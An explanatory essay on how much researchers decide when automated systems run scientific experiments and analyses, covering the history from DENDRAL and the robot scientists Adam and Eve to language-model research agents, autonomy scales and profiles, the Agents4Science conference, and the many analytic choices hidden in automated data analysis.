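# Human involvement in automated research and the loss of researcher judgement

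## What researchers decide, and how machines came to share the work

Automated research is scientific work in which machines carry out tasks that researchers used to do, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments, analysing data or writing up results. People take part in nearly all of it, but their roles vary widely. A scientist may plan every experiment while a robot only moves the liquids, or software may plan the experiments while a technician refills the supplies. The effect of these differences depends on what researchers contribute, and much of that is making decisions.

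### The steps of a research project

A research project has roughly seven steps: choosing a question, designing a test, running it, analysing the data, interpreting the result, checking it, and deciding whether it is worth having. Real projects move back and forth between these steps, but the list is good enough to show where decisions occur. Every step involves routine work and at least one decision that no rule settles.

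Researchers have to decide which questions are worth a year of work, and knowing which ones are feasible is not enough to make that choice. For example, biologists know that yeast contains certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) without knowing which genes encode them. A researcher could look for one of these genes, but could also choose a different enzyme or a problem that has nothing to do with enzymes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey by the computer scientist who led the building of the first robot scientists, includes spotting questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" among the things people still do better than machines.

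The researcher then designs the experiment. One option is to delete a suspected gene, feed the altered yeast various nutrients and compare its growth with that of normal yeast. Growth is easy to measure but is indirect evidence. Purifying the protein and testing whether it drives the reaction would be more direct but more laborious, so the researcher has to judge how much directness to give up. While the experiment runs, somebody has to decide whether an oddity deserves a second look. For *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research*, Douglas (2025) interviewed an automation engineer who feared that robots would miss "quite minute but incredibly important details" at this point.

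Once the data are in, researchers also choose which faulty-looking samples to drop and which comparison to make. King points out that an analysis can be mathematically correct and still answer the wrong question. If it shows that the altered yeast grows differently, the deleted gene may encode the enzyme, or it may do something else that affects growth. If the yeast grows normally, the hypothesis may be false, or the experiment may not have worked. King lists telling a failed theory from a failed experiment among the abilities that more autonomous systems still have to acquire.

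When researchers check a result, they have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on what people will do with the result. Finally, they have to judge what the result is worth. A correct result may repeat what somebody published years ago, or it may be new but of no use to anyone. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) distinguish novelty, which requires a comparison with earlier work, from usefulness, which requires a judgement about what the result makes possible.

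### Judgement, agency and the human in the loop

Researcher judgement means the decisions a researcher makes, when no rule gives the answer, about what to test, what a result means, whether to believe it and whether it is worth having. Many laboratory decisions fall outside this definition, such as choosing a pipette to suit the volume, because the answer is in the manual.

Agency is the power to make the choices that shape a result. A technician who follows a protocol exactly is carrying out choices already made, so the work may take great skill but involve very little agency. The same is true of a robot doing that work. Douglas argues that researchers who give a robot a procedure they designed themselves lose no understanding of the process. The protocol contains the scientific content, and the researchers can check the records to see whether the robot followed it.

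People may object when software produces the plan itself. One of Douglas's interviewees, who builds models for wildlife conservation, said environmental managers dislike being told that a plan is optimal: "They don't like having their agency taken away." The models are usually built to optimize a single objective, while the managers have several, including some that the model leaves out. The interviewee said managers often praise the computed plan but don't use it.

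The phrase *human-in-the-loop* describes any arrangement in which a person takes part in an automated process. It is popular but not very informative, because it doesn't specify how much the person does or at which step. Douglas interviewed 18 researchers at a national science agency between November 2022 and May 2023, and analysed 16 of the interviews. To one automation engineer, the humans in the loop were the technicians and chemists whom robots would not fully replace. A conservation researcher wanted people there to handle unexpected situations, and another wanted them "at every step, to check". The sample was small and came from a single employer, and the participants did not yet have much experience with language models, the text-producing programs behind today's chatbots.

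Later uses of "human-in-the-loop" are no more precise. *BrainPilot* is a research agent for brain science, meaning a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out research tasks with little supervision. *BrainPilot* (2026) includes under the term refining the question, supplying background knowledge, reviewing the methods before a run and validating the conclusions after it, which together make up most of the judgement in a project. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots make and test materials through the night. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes how a jammed rack or a spilled sample sends an alert to a sleeping graduate student, who can log in, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault. This student is also in the loop, but clearing a jam involves hardly any of the decisions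 in the yeast example. Other people at the A-Lab set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. The same phrase covers all of these people, which is one reason why King and others have proposed numbered levels of autonomy.

### What the research is for

How much it matters who decides also depends on the purpose of the work. Douglas, drawing on the philosophers David Resnik and Paul Humphreys, distinguishes the epistemic goal of knowing and understanding the world from the practical goal of predicting what will happen in it and changing it. Much research serves both goals, since understanding how a parasite lives, for example, helps people kill it.

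But a machine can advance the practical goal without adding to human understanding. Suppose a model whose workings nobody can follow predicts that a certain compound will kill the parasite, and the compound does. Patients benefit, but nobody has learned why it works. Humphreys holds that on the epistemic view, an explanation must be one that people can understand, so a discovery of this kind still lacks an explanation. He also worries that people who do not understand the science they rely on are more likely to make errors with it and may find fewer applications for it.

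One conservation modeller told Douglas that a plan simple enough for managers to interpret might perform 10 per cent worse than the best available one. The modeller also distinguished experiments meant to discover something from those meant to maximise an outcome, and thought the risks were lower in discovery because a failure there can teach a great deal. The history of automated research includes both kinds of experiment.

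### From DENDRAL to research agents

Early discovery programs worked on data that people had already collected. DENDRAL, developed by chemists and computer scientists at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. It combined rules taken from chemists with a search through possible structures. BACON, a project of the computer scientists Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, rediscovered known scientific laws by trying out ratios and products of the quantities in a table until one stayed constant. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, note that BACON and similar programs relied on an experimenter to enter the data, or on simulated experiments. Arguably, whoever chose which quantities to measure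 had already done a good part of the work of discovery.

Adam, the first robot scientist, ran its own experiments. King's group had it in place by the end of 2005 and used it on the yeast problem described above. Its software searched a model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes for enzymes with no known gene, looked up the genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis. Other programs designed the growth comparisons, robots carried them out at up to about a thousand a day, and statistical software tested whether the differences in growth supported the hypothesis.

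*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reported 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed the statistical test. The researchers then purified the proteins from three of the genes by hand and tested them directly, and the results agreed with the conclusions of the machine, Adam. For six hypotheses, the researchers found strong evidence already in the literature. Adam had treated these enzymes as open cases only because its database was incomplete, so its conclusions about them were correct but not new.

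One of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. Its growth data fitted the hypothesis that a certain gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase. But biologists already knew that the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include this kind of regulation, so the software could not consider that explanation. Sparkes and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect, but allow that the gene might have both functions.

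King, Rowland and colleagues wrote that, once the infrastructure was in place, Adam needed no human intellectual intervention to run simple cycles of experiment. But that infrastructure included the metabolic model, the database, the method for generating hypotheses, the type of experiment and the statistics, so people had settled the question and the form of any possible answer before the experiments began. The researchers considered the objection that Adam's discoveries were therefore implicit in the set-up. They conceded that the knowledge was "of a modest kind" but replied that it was not trivial, since one group of results helped to clarify a puzzle that had stood for 50 years.

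Eve, the successor, looked for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes its three modes. Eve first tested a random part of a chemical library, then retested the promising compounds, and then learned a statistical relation between a compound's structure and its activity. It used this relation to choose the next batch of 64 compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity and those with the most uncertain predictions. People picked the diseases and target proteins. They also engineered the yeast strains for each test, which took about a month of one person's time. The best-known finding was that TNP-470, which others had investigated as a cancer treatment, strongly inhibits an enzyme of a malaria parasite. This finding came from the screening and retesting modes, without the learning mode.

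Even so, the learning cycle is the part that lasted. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm picks the next experiment, robots run it, and the result feeds the next choice. King traces this design to Eve, and the more ambitious idea of a machine that reasons about hypotheses to Adam. He is writing about his own machines, but *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review by other researchers, also describes the pair as the template for later self-driving laboratories. Many of these laboratories serve the practical goal more directly than the epistemic one, because they can search for a better catalyst or material without stating a hypothesis about why it is better.

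Language models let a single system attempt more steps of the research. The AI Scientist, released in 2024, proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran the code, wrote a paper and had another model review it. The first version needed a human-written template for each experiment, but the 2025 version did not. Gusev and Bernal Neira count several more systems since 2024 that cover all or part of the research cycle, though in most of them a person still chooses the question or the dataset. King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has also connected an older system, Eve, to language models and automated reasoning. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the combined system can identify questions about yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes.

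By late 2026 agents could do much of the routine work of theoretical and computational research, and they had proved new results on famous problems in mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available agents a field or topic and no ideas, and within weeks had material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas. They have checked only part of it and found no major scientific error in that part. In a sixth area, catalysis, the agents produced eight programmes of proposed experiments, but nobody has run any of them. Physical research moves more slowly. One reason, Zitnik explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), is that a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Another is the apparatus. Bai, Zhao and colleagues write in *Self-Building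 Labs* (2026) that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures their builders provided for, and that for a new kind of experiment, specialists typically have to spend a lot of time integrating hardware and writing software. Their system, presented in November 2026, starts to take over this work. Its agents used photographs and device details to build a simulation of the laboratory and write the control programs. After a person had approved the plan, they made light-emitting nanocrystals in a 96-well plate, using instruments that people had designed and manufactured.

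Recent surveys tend to give researchers the same remaining role. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to stay central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability, and Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, see the researcher moving towards steering and oversight. These are expectations, and the division of work between people and machines has already shifted once within a few years. In Douglas's interviews of 2022 and 2023, data analysis was the part of research that one engineer, whose job was to automate laboratories, was unwilling to automate. Lotz and Wenzel now list it among the tasks that researchers can delegate.

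## Scales and profiles of human involvement

An autonomy level is a single rank for how much of the work a system does without human intervention. These levels treat human involvement as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. The first well-known scale was for remote-controlled undersea machines, and researchers have since written others for laboratories and research agents.

### Ten levels of automation

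*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels between manual work and full automation. According to O’Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person hears about it afterwards. At level 10 it does the whole task alone. In a laboratory that runs overnight, a level 5 system would wait if nobody answered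 its message, while a level 6 system would start the experiment.

The idea spread to aviation, where people had argued for years about whether pilots and air traffic controllers should stay in the loop. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, says the debate is really about which level of automation to use, not a binary choice. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that engineers had discussed middle levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they stay aware of the situation and avoid the poor performance of people who are out of the loop.

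It is still hard to place a system on a single scale if it does one part of a job alone and leaves another part to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own range from manual to automatic, and a system can be at a different point on each. For example, a microscope might photograph and count cells, while a biologist decides which sample comes next and a technician loads it. The first two functions are highly automated here, and the last two are almost entirely manual.

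Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give operators new coordination work. Graduate students at the A-Lab do this kind of new work when the lab's alerts wake them at night.

The four functions fit research only partly, because they start after somebody has a goal. The operator of an undersea vehicle usually knows what it should find or retrieve. In research, two of the main decisions are which goal to pursue and, afterwards, whether the result was worth having.

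### Scales made for research

Holland and Davies published a seven-level scale in 2020 that ranks physical work in laboratories, and Douglas reproduces it. Washing glassware by hand is level 1. Levels 2 to 4 cover hand tools, from a scalpel through an adjustable pipette to a powered dispenser. Level 5 covers machines that do a single task, such as a centrifuge, and level 6 covers machines that people can reconfigure for different tasks. Level 7 is a fully automatic system.

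Douglas notes that below level 7, people still design the experiments and analyse the data. A laboratory can therefore move from level 1 to level 6 without its researchers giving up any decision about what to test or what the results mean. The last level differs because it includes self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm picks the experiments.

King ranks human intervention in the scientific process as a whole, and proposes one framework of six levels in place of several overlapping ones.

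| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performs only the calculations or searches that somebody asks for | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2 | Combines several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research programme and intervene repeatedly |
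| 3 | Selects and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model, within a fixed question and a fixed range of experiments | Specify the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Formulates subsidiary questions and runs a whole programme within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

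The biggest change for researcher judgement comes between levels 3 and 4, where the system starts to frame its own questions. But a higher level does not mean better science, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system's work is trivial or wrong. King wants autonomy reported separately from how well a system performs, how often it errs, how many fields it covers and how important its discoveries are.

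*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research agents, has five levels, L0 to L4. The middle levels are separated by who has the authority to validate results. At L0 people do everything that matters. At L1 they use AI to help with tasks such as searching the literature or drafting. At L2 the AI carries out substantial parts of the research, such as writing code and running analyses, but people decide whether to continue a line of work and whether its results are valid. An L3 system would organize larger parts of the project and produce credible results without people routinely checking each important step. An L4 system would do research from beginning to end, though institutions might still audit it afterwards.

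On this scale, covering more steps isn't enough for a system to reach L3. The AI Scientist goes from an idea to a finished paper, yet *AutoResearch AI* places it at L2 because researchers still have to establish whether its results are valid, new and reproducible. The survey describes current systems as approaching L3 but not yet reaching it, and treats L4 as an upper limit for analysis.

### How one system gets several ranks

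*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also uses numbered levels, but it puts systems that run from idea to report at L3, while *AutoResearch AI* puts the same kind of system at L2. The levels differ because *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the higher level to systems that can run the steps, while *AutoResearch AI* reserves it for systems that people can safely stop checking.

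Ranks are hard to assign even within one scheme. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 working systems, and when a second person coded the systems, the two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about whether the developers had released their code and other files. Nine systems reach L4, which here means a closed loop, where results feed back into further work. In seven of the nine, the loop consists of mechanical re-runs, so a high rank can reflect little more than a program's ability to run itself again. The developers of an eighth claim more but report no external check. Only the ninth has an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

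The ranks given to a physical laboratory can differ widely, as they do for the A-Lab. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a scale for large shared facilities, gives the A-Lab as an example of its top level, 5, and describes its scientific loop as entirely independent of human supervision. That description is hard to reconcile with the work of the students who clear its jams at night and the colleagues who set its direction. King's wording for level 3 seems to fit better, since people specify the laboratory's purpose and what its robots can do.

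*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* also argues that not every laboratory should aim for the top of the scale. A shared national facility serves many users with different experiments, and a failure at one of its instruments is expensive. The paper considers full autonomy an unacceptable risk there and recommends levels 3 and 4, with human supervision at level 4.

Part of the disagreement comes from scales that rank different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts general scales for AI agents by whether they measure the agent's performance on tasks, its role towards the user, or the user's role towards it. One performance scale adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. A scale based on the agent's role has levels such as consultant, collaborator and expert. An agent could score high on performance and still act only when consulted, so "level 3" means little unless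 the reader knows which scale it belongs to.

### From one rank to a profile

People who use AI throughout a project tend to find that its autonomy varies from task to task. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and for searching with tools, reports how much responsibility its team thought AI agents could take in 11 kinds of AI research and development work. Nine core contributors each rated every task from level 1 to level 5, and the team then agreed on one level per task. They put running and monitoring experiments, and the engineering needed to deploy a model, at level 4, where AI plans and carries out the work within objectives set by humans. They put designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm at level 2, and no contributor rated either above 3. The other seven tasks were at level 3. The team concluded that autonomy is "better described per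 task" than by one level for the whole workflow. An average of about 3 would have hidden the difference between running experiments and designing the model. These ratings are one team's opinions.

An autonomy profile goes further and lists, decision by decision, whether a person or a machine decides. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of systems that conduct physical experiments, build theirs from four questions:

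- Who chooses the scientific objective?
- Who chooses the next experiment or measurement?
- Who handles the physical execution, including recovery when something fails?
- Who determines whether the evidence supports the claim?

Human involvement can be low in one part of a research project and high in another. The Mars rover Perseverance carries an instrument called PIXL, which recognizes interesting points on a rock and measures them for longer. It selects the points itself, but the mission team specifies which kinds to prefer and interprets the readings. In other projects, a robot may move samples and an algorithm may choose reactions, while an expert has to identify the products.

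Xu and colleagues divide a workflow into six decisions that people can delegate: bringing the specimen and the instrument together, preparing the specimen, selecting the next experiment, choosing how to measure, interpreting the signal, and confirming the finding. They state explicitly that these are not successive levels of automation. A platform that follows a script can automate preparation and measurement while people select experiments and interpret results, or an optimization program can select the experiment while a person mixes the chemicals. Xu and colleagues record the scientific objective separately, as an input that a person or institution provides.

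The profile also covers human work before, during and after a run. RoboChem, a system that optimizes light-driven chemical reactions, handles the liquids, measures the yield and chooses the next conditions. Researchers define the range of conditions it can try, prepare the stock solutions beforehand and isolate the products afterwards. Reporting only the hours that RoboChem ran unattended would leave out the researchers' work.

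Profiles are less convenient than levels. A funder can write a rule for every system above level 3, but a profile's four answers do not rank systems, and their quality depends on what the laboratory discloses. When Xu and colleagues compared 28 workflows, they had to mark some entries as unresolved, because a machine may have a capability that the report does not mention. A profile also does not show whether a finding is true, since a scripted platform that makes no choices can produce strong evidence if its measurements are good.

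### One catalyst search in three laboratories

An invented example shows what a single rank leaves out. Three chemists, Vera, Omar and Petra, each want a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into methanol. Each picks the reaction and ten metals to combine, and chooses to maximise the yield after one hour. All three use the same algorithm to choose 60 batches of ten mixtures and the same software to analyse the results.

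In Vera's laboratory, robots mix and test the catalysts. Vera then remakes the best three by hand and measures their products on a different instrument. One of the high yields came from a contaminant, so Vera drops that catalyst. Omar's laboratory has the same robots, but software picks the best catalyst and drafts the report, which Omar signs without opening the data. In Petra's laboratory, technicians mix and test each batch by hand, type in the measurements and wait for the next list. Petra then checks the best catalysts as carefully as Vera does.

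| | Vera | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's level | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AutoResearch level | L2 | L2 on paper | L2 |
| Who chooses the objective | Vera | Omar | Petra |
| Who chooses the next experiment | Algorithm | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| Who handles the execution | Robots | Robots | Technicians |
| Who decides whether the evidence supports the claim | Vera | Software, with Omar's signature | Petra |
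| Human work after the run | Remaking and remeasuring the winners | Signing | Remaking and remeasuring the winners |

Vera's and Omar's laboratories are at the same level on King's scale because in both the system selects and runs experiments within a fixed question, even though they differ in whether anybody judged the result. Petra's laboratory is one level lower because people have to carry out the tests and pass the results back to the software, although she and Vera make the same scientific decisions.

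The AutoResearch scale is more relevant because its levels depend on validation, but it still fits Omar's laboratory badly. L2 requires people to inspect whether the results are valid, and Omar does not inspect anything. L3 requires a system that produces credible results without that inspection, and nobody has shown that Omar's software can do so. The laboratory would probably report L2, because Omar is formally the validator.

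Omar's involvement is nominal, which means that he is formally in charge or signs off but lacks the time, information or skill to change the outcome. One manager may be trained to spot the contaminant but have no time to look, often because results arrive faster than anyone can read them. Another may have the time but see only a summary, and a third may see all the data but not know what a contaminant looks like. Even a profile records nominal involvement correctly only if the person filling it in describes what actually happened, rather than just writing "Omar" in the last answer.

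### Agents4Science: shares of the work in practice

The Agents4Science conference applied a scale of involvement to many papers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) organized the conference, which was held online on October 22, 2025, and describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Each paper had to have an AI system as first author that contributed substantially to planning, execution and writing, and people could be co-authors. The organizers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. AI reviewers assessed the other 253, human experts also read the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organizers accepted 48. Nearly two thirds of the complete submissions were about AI and machine learning.

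The authors declared the share of human and AI contribution in one of four bands:

- A: at least 95 per cent human
- B: 50 to 95 per cent human
- C: 50 to 95 per cent AI
- D: at least 95 per cent AI

They did this separately for four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiment, analysing the data and interpreting the results, and writing the paper. The form is therefore a kind of profile, though it records shares of the work rather than who made the decisions.

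People did more of the hypothesis and design work themselves and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. The *ZGCM-1* team's ratings show a similar pattern, with AI having less autonomy in design than in running experiments.

The most common pattern, band D at every stage, accounted for 23.3 per cent of submissions but only 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the better work tended to involve people more, but the evidence is thin. With 48 accepted papers, 14.9 per cent is about seven papers, compared with the eleven or so expected from the share among all submissions. Chance could easily produce a difference of four papers. There is almost no gap on a looser measure, with AI doing most of the work at every stage in 56.7 per cent of submissions and 55.3 per cent of accepted papers.

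A larger sample would not fix the other weaknesses. The shares are the authors' own estimates, and nobody checked them against records of the work. Authors also had a reason to report a high AI share, because only AI-led papers were admitted. That rule excluded ordinary human-led research, so we can't use the figures to compare it with AI-led work. The authors who handed everything to an AI may also have differed from the others in experience, effort or choice of problem. Any of these differences could affect acceptance, so we can't tell from the figures whether more human involvement improves research.

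### Why a share of the work is not a share of the decisions

The form did not specify what its percentages of contribution measure. They could be shares of hours, lines of code, words or ideas, and the choice can change the band. One of the form's stages combines designing an experiment with implementing it. Vera could honestly choose band D by counting tests, since machines ran all 600, or a band with a human majority by counting the choices that determined what those tests could find, such as the metals and the measure of success.

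Decisions also differ in their effect. When Vera limits the search to ten metals, the algorithm cannot find any mixture containing an eleventh, however well it searches. A poorly chosen batch wastes one sixtieth of the tests, and the algorithm can adjust in the next one. Choosing the metals might take Vera an afternoon, a tiny part of the project's labour, but it affects the outcome more than any single batch does. The degree of involvement therefore depends on how many of the decisions people make and how much those decisions affect the result.

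Some researchers have tried to count decisions directly. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents for chemistry, suggests reporting a human-intervention rate alongside the autonomy level:

R = N(gate) / N(decision)

Here N(gate) is the number of points at which a person must step in before the work can continue, and N(decision) is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. The review pairs this measure with the share of attempts in which a system completes a given feedback loop. Together, the two figures can distinguish between systems at the same level that differ in reliability or dependence on people.

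The rate is a better measure than hours, but it depends on what someone chooses to count as a decision. Suppose Vera's procedure requires human approval at four points: the list of metals, the start of the robot run, the end of the search and the final claim. If each of the algorithm's 60 batches counts as a consequential decision, the rate is 4 out of 64, or about 6 per cent. If following the algorithm counts as one decision, the rate for the same procedure is 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent.

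Omar's procedure has the same four approval points as Vera's, so their rates are equal under either method of counting. Vera's final approval came after a new synthesis and a second measurement, and it removed a false result, whereas Omar gave final approval after glancing at a summary. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need to know what each chemist saw before approving, how long they had, and how often they refused or changed anything.

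## Automated experiments and data analysis: who makes the choices

A laboratory can automate both its pipetting and its statistics. A pipetting robot usually carries out choices that somebody has already made, but analysis software often makes some choices itself, and researchers may never learn that there was a choice to make.

### Following a protocol or trusting a model

According to Douglas, researchers lose no understanding when a robot follows their own protocol, even when a result surprises them. If the altered yeast grows unexpectedly fast and the records show that the robot did what it should, the surprise comes from the yeast or the protocol. The researcher understands both as well as if a technician had done the work, regardless of how the robot's software moves its arm.

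The situation is different when a model's choices produce the result. Suppose a conservation model recommends protecting a valley that no ecologist would have picked. If the researchers can't see which features of the data led to the recommendation, they can't tell whether it is an error or reflects something real. Douglas argues that in this case the scientific knowledge went into building and training the model, so the model itself is being tested.

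The research institute Ai2 had a similar problem with AutoDiscovery, its system for finding hypotheses in data. In work with researchers from Providence, an American health system, AutoDiscovery produced hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. The system became much more useful once the researchers added their own knowledge.

The distinction is less sharp when people can test the output separately. One of Douglas's interviewees described software that proposes ten designs for a wind turbine blade, simulates the air flowing over each, and uses the results to propose better ones. Perhaps nobody knows why the software arrived at a particular shape, but engineers can build a scale model and test it. Douglas accepts that they may lose some understanding at first, but expects them to regain it through testing. Researchers can rarely test a data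 analysis separately without repeating the whole experiment. They analyse the growth data because nobody yet knows what the gene does, so they have no right answer to compare with the software's.

### What researchers were willing to hand over

Douglas's interviewees at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, saw many benefits in laboratory robots, but the two who discussed automated data analysis were wary of it. One, the engineer who was unwilling to automate it, worried about false positives and false negatives. The other asked how biased, accurate and reproducible the algorithms were. Their reluctance is more interesting because both automate laboratories for a living, although they are only two people.

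A third engineer feared that robots would miss small details and therefore chance discoveries. Douglas considers the reply that automated analysis would catch anything unusual a researcher might notice, and much more. This reply depends on the kind of analysis that the other two engineers distrusted. Douglas also suggests that a researcher's intuition may work during the experiment but not when reading the data afterwards. What can be noticed afterwards also depends on what the instruments record. One materials scientist described sensors that log temperature and humidity, and cameras that take photographs when something changes. This equipment would record a change of colour but not a strange smell.

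After their "optimal" plans put off environmental managers, the modellers built rules of thumb that the managers could recognize as sensible. They also added more objectives to the models, which gives the managers back some of the choice.

These interviews date from around the time ChatGPT first appeared. In November 2026 Ai2 published interviews with 17 scientists under the title *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Many found AI agents appealing for processing large datasets and writing code. They were concerned about whether they could check the work and see what the agent had done, whether it protected private information and avoided bias, and who would be responsible for the findings. Checking the final answer was not enough to address these concerns, and they might also need to know whether the agent had followed the requested method, which sources it had left out and which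 files it had opened.

The scientists disagreed about what to delegate. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Ai2, which makes AI tools for scientists, called the study exploratory. The two sets of interviews covered different countries, employers and fields, so they aren't enough to show that scientists have changed their minds about automated analysis.

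Studies of actual use suggest that many scientists now delegate at least some of their data analysis to AI. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists. They found that scientists use language models for general analysis and coding, and report substantial demand for ways to verify the output. The Agents4Science authors had likewise left more of the analysis than of the design to AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so the remaining two thirds did not necessarily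 go unexamined. Many of the researchers on the Gemini and ChatGPT studies work for Google and OpenAI, which sell these systems.

### Where a default replaces a decision

A default is the choice that software makes when nobody has specified another. Programmers set the defaults in an ordinary statistics program, while a language model's defaults tend to be whatever was common in its training data. Archambault, Beecham and colleagues (2024), in *Some risks and opportunities of automated data analysis*, point out that a method's popularity is a poor guide to whether it suits the problem. A model that suggests the most probable analysis can miss a rarer one that fits better.

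A researcher who has growth readings from altered and normal yeast might ask an agent whether the two differ. The agent has to make at least five kinds of choice before it can answer. Real examples of these choices come from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), in which two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, analysed international survey data on immigration and social policy.

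The agent first has to decide which data to exclude. Suppose a few of the small wells that hold the yeast show no growth. The robot may have failed to fill them, in which case they should be excluded. Or deleting the gene may have killed the cells, in which case they are the main finding. A standard rule that drops extreme readings treats both cases alike. In the survey data, an income of 999,996 means the person didn't answer. Software that doesn't recognize the code would treat these people as very rich.

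The agent may then transform the readings. Comparing raw growth measures how much more one strain grew than another, while comparing logarithms measures how many times more, and only somebody who knows the biology can say which comparison matters. The survey agents had to fit education codes from different years into three categories, and there was more than one defensible way to do it.

The statistical model is another choice. A simple comparison of averages treats every well as a separate piece of evidence, although wells on the same plate share its temperature and humidity. The survey agents had to choose how to measure immigration. Claude Code's main analysis normally included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, so that it could estimate the effect of each with the other held constant. Codex normally analysed them separately, because the two numbers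 are closely related and their effects are hard to tell apart. The two agents were therefore answering slightly different questions. The 20 human teams in the comparison sample ran 342 models, none of which used both numbers as main variables in the way Claude Code did.

The agent also has to decide what counts as the outcome. Yeast growth could mean the fastest rate of growth, the final density of cells or the delay before growth begins, and a missing gene might affect only one of them. If the researcher just writes "growth" in the prompt, the agent will pick one.

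The last choice is when to stop. A laboratory can stop after a planned number of plates or keep adding more until the difference looks convincing, and an analyst can stop after one model or try fifty. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code the same instructions, three of the Codex runs stopped after two estimates, while one Claude Code run produced 107.

People analyse by habit as well, and they often don't report what they did. The published study behind the survey task did not say how its researchers handled the 999,996 code. But a person who works through the data step by step has chances to change course. Archambault and colleagues note that analysts often revise the question itself after an early look at the data, for example because it doesn't contain what they had assumed. An automated system that returns only the answer takes away those chances.

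### How many analyses fit the same data

These choices multiply. The yeast researcher could easily face eight of them with two options each:

- keep or drop the wells with no growth
- keep or drop the wells at the edge of the plate, where liquid evaporates faster
- use raw readings or logarithms
- measure the growth rate or the final density
- allow for differences between plates or ignore them
- compare each altered strain with normal yeast on its own plate or on all plates
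- test for slower growth only or for any difference
- stop at the planned number of plates or add another batch

This gives 2^8 = 256 different analyses of one experiment. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this situation the "garden of forking paths".

The number matters because each analysis has some chance of producing a false alarm. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if, supposing there were no real effect, data at least this extreme would turn up no more than 5 per cent of the time. A single test of a gene that does nothing therefore has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to find something. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

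1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. Anyone who runs all 20 and reports only the best one is more likely than not to report an effect that doesn't exist.

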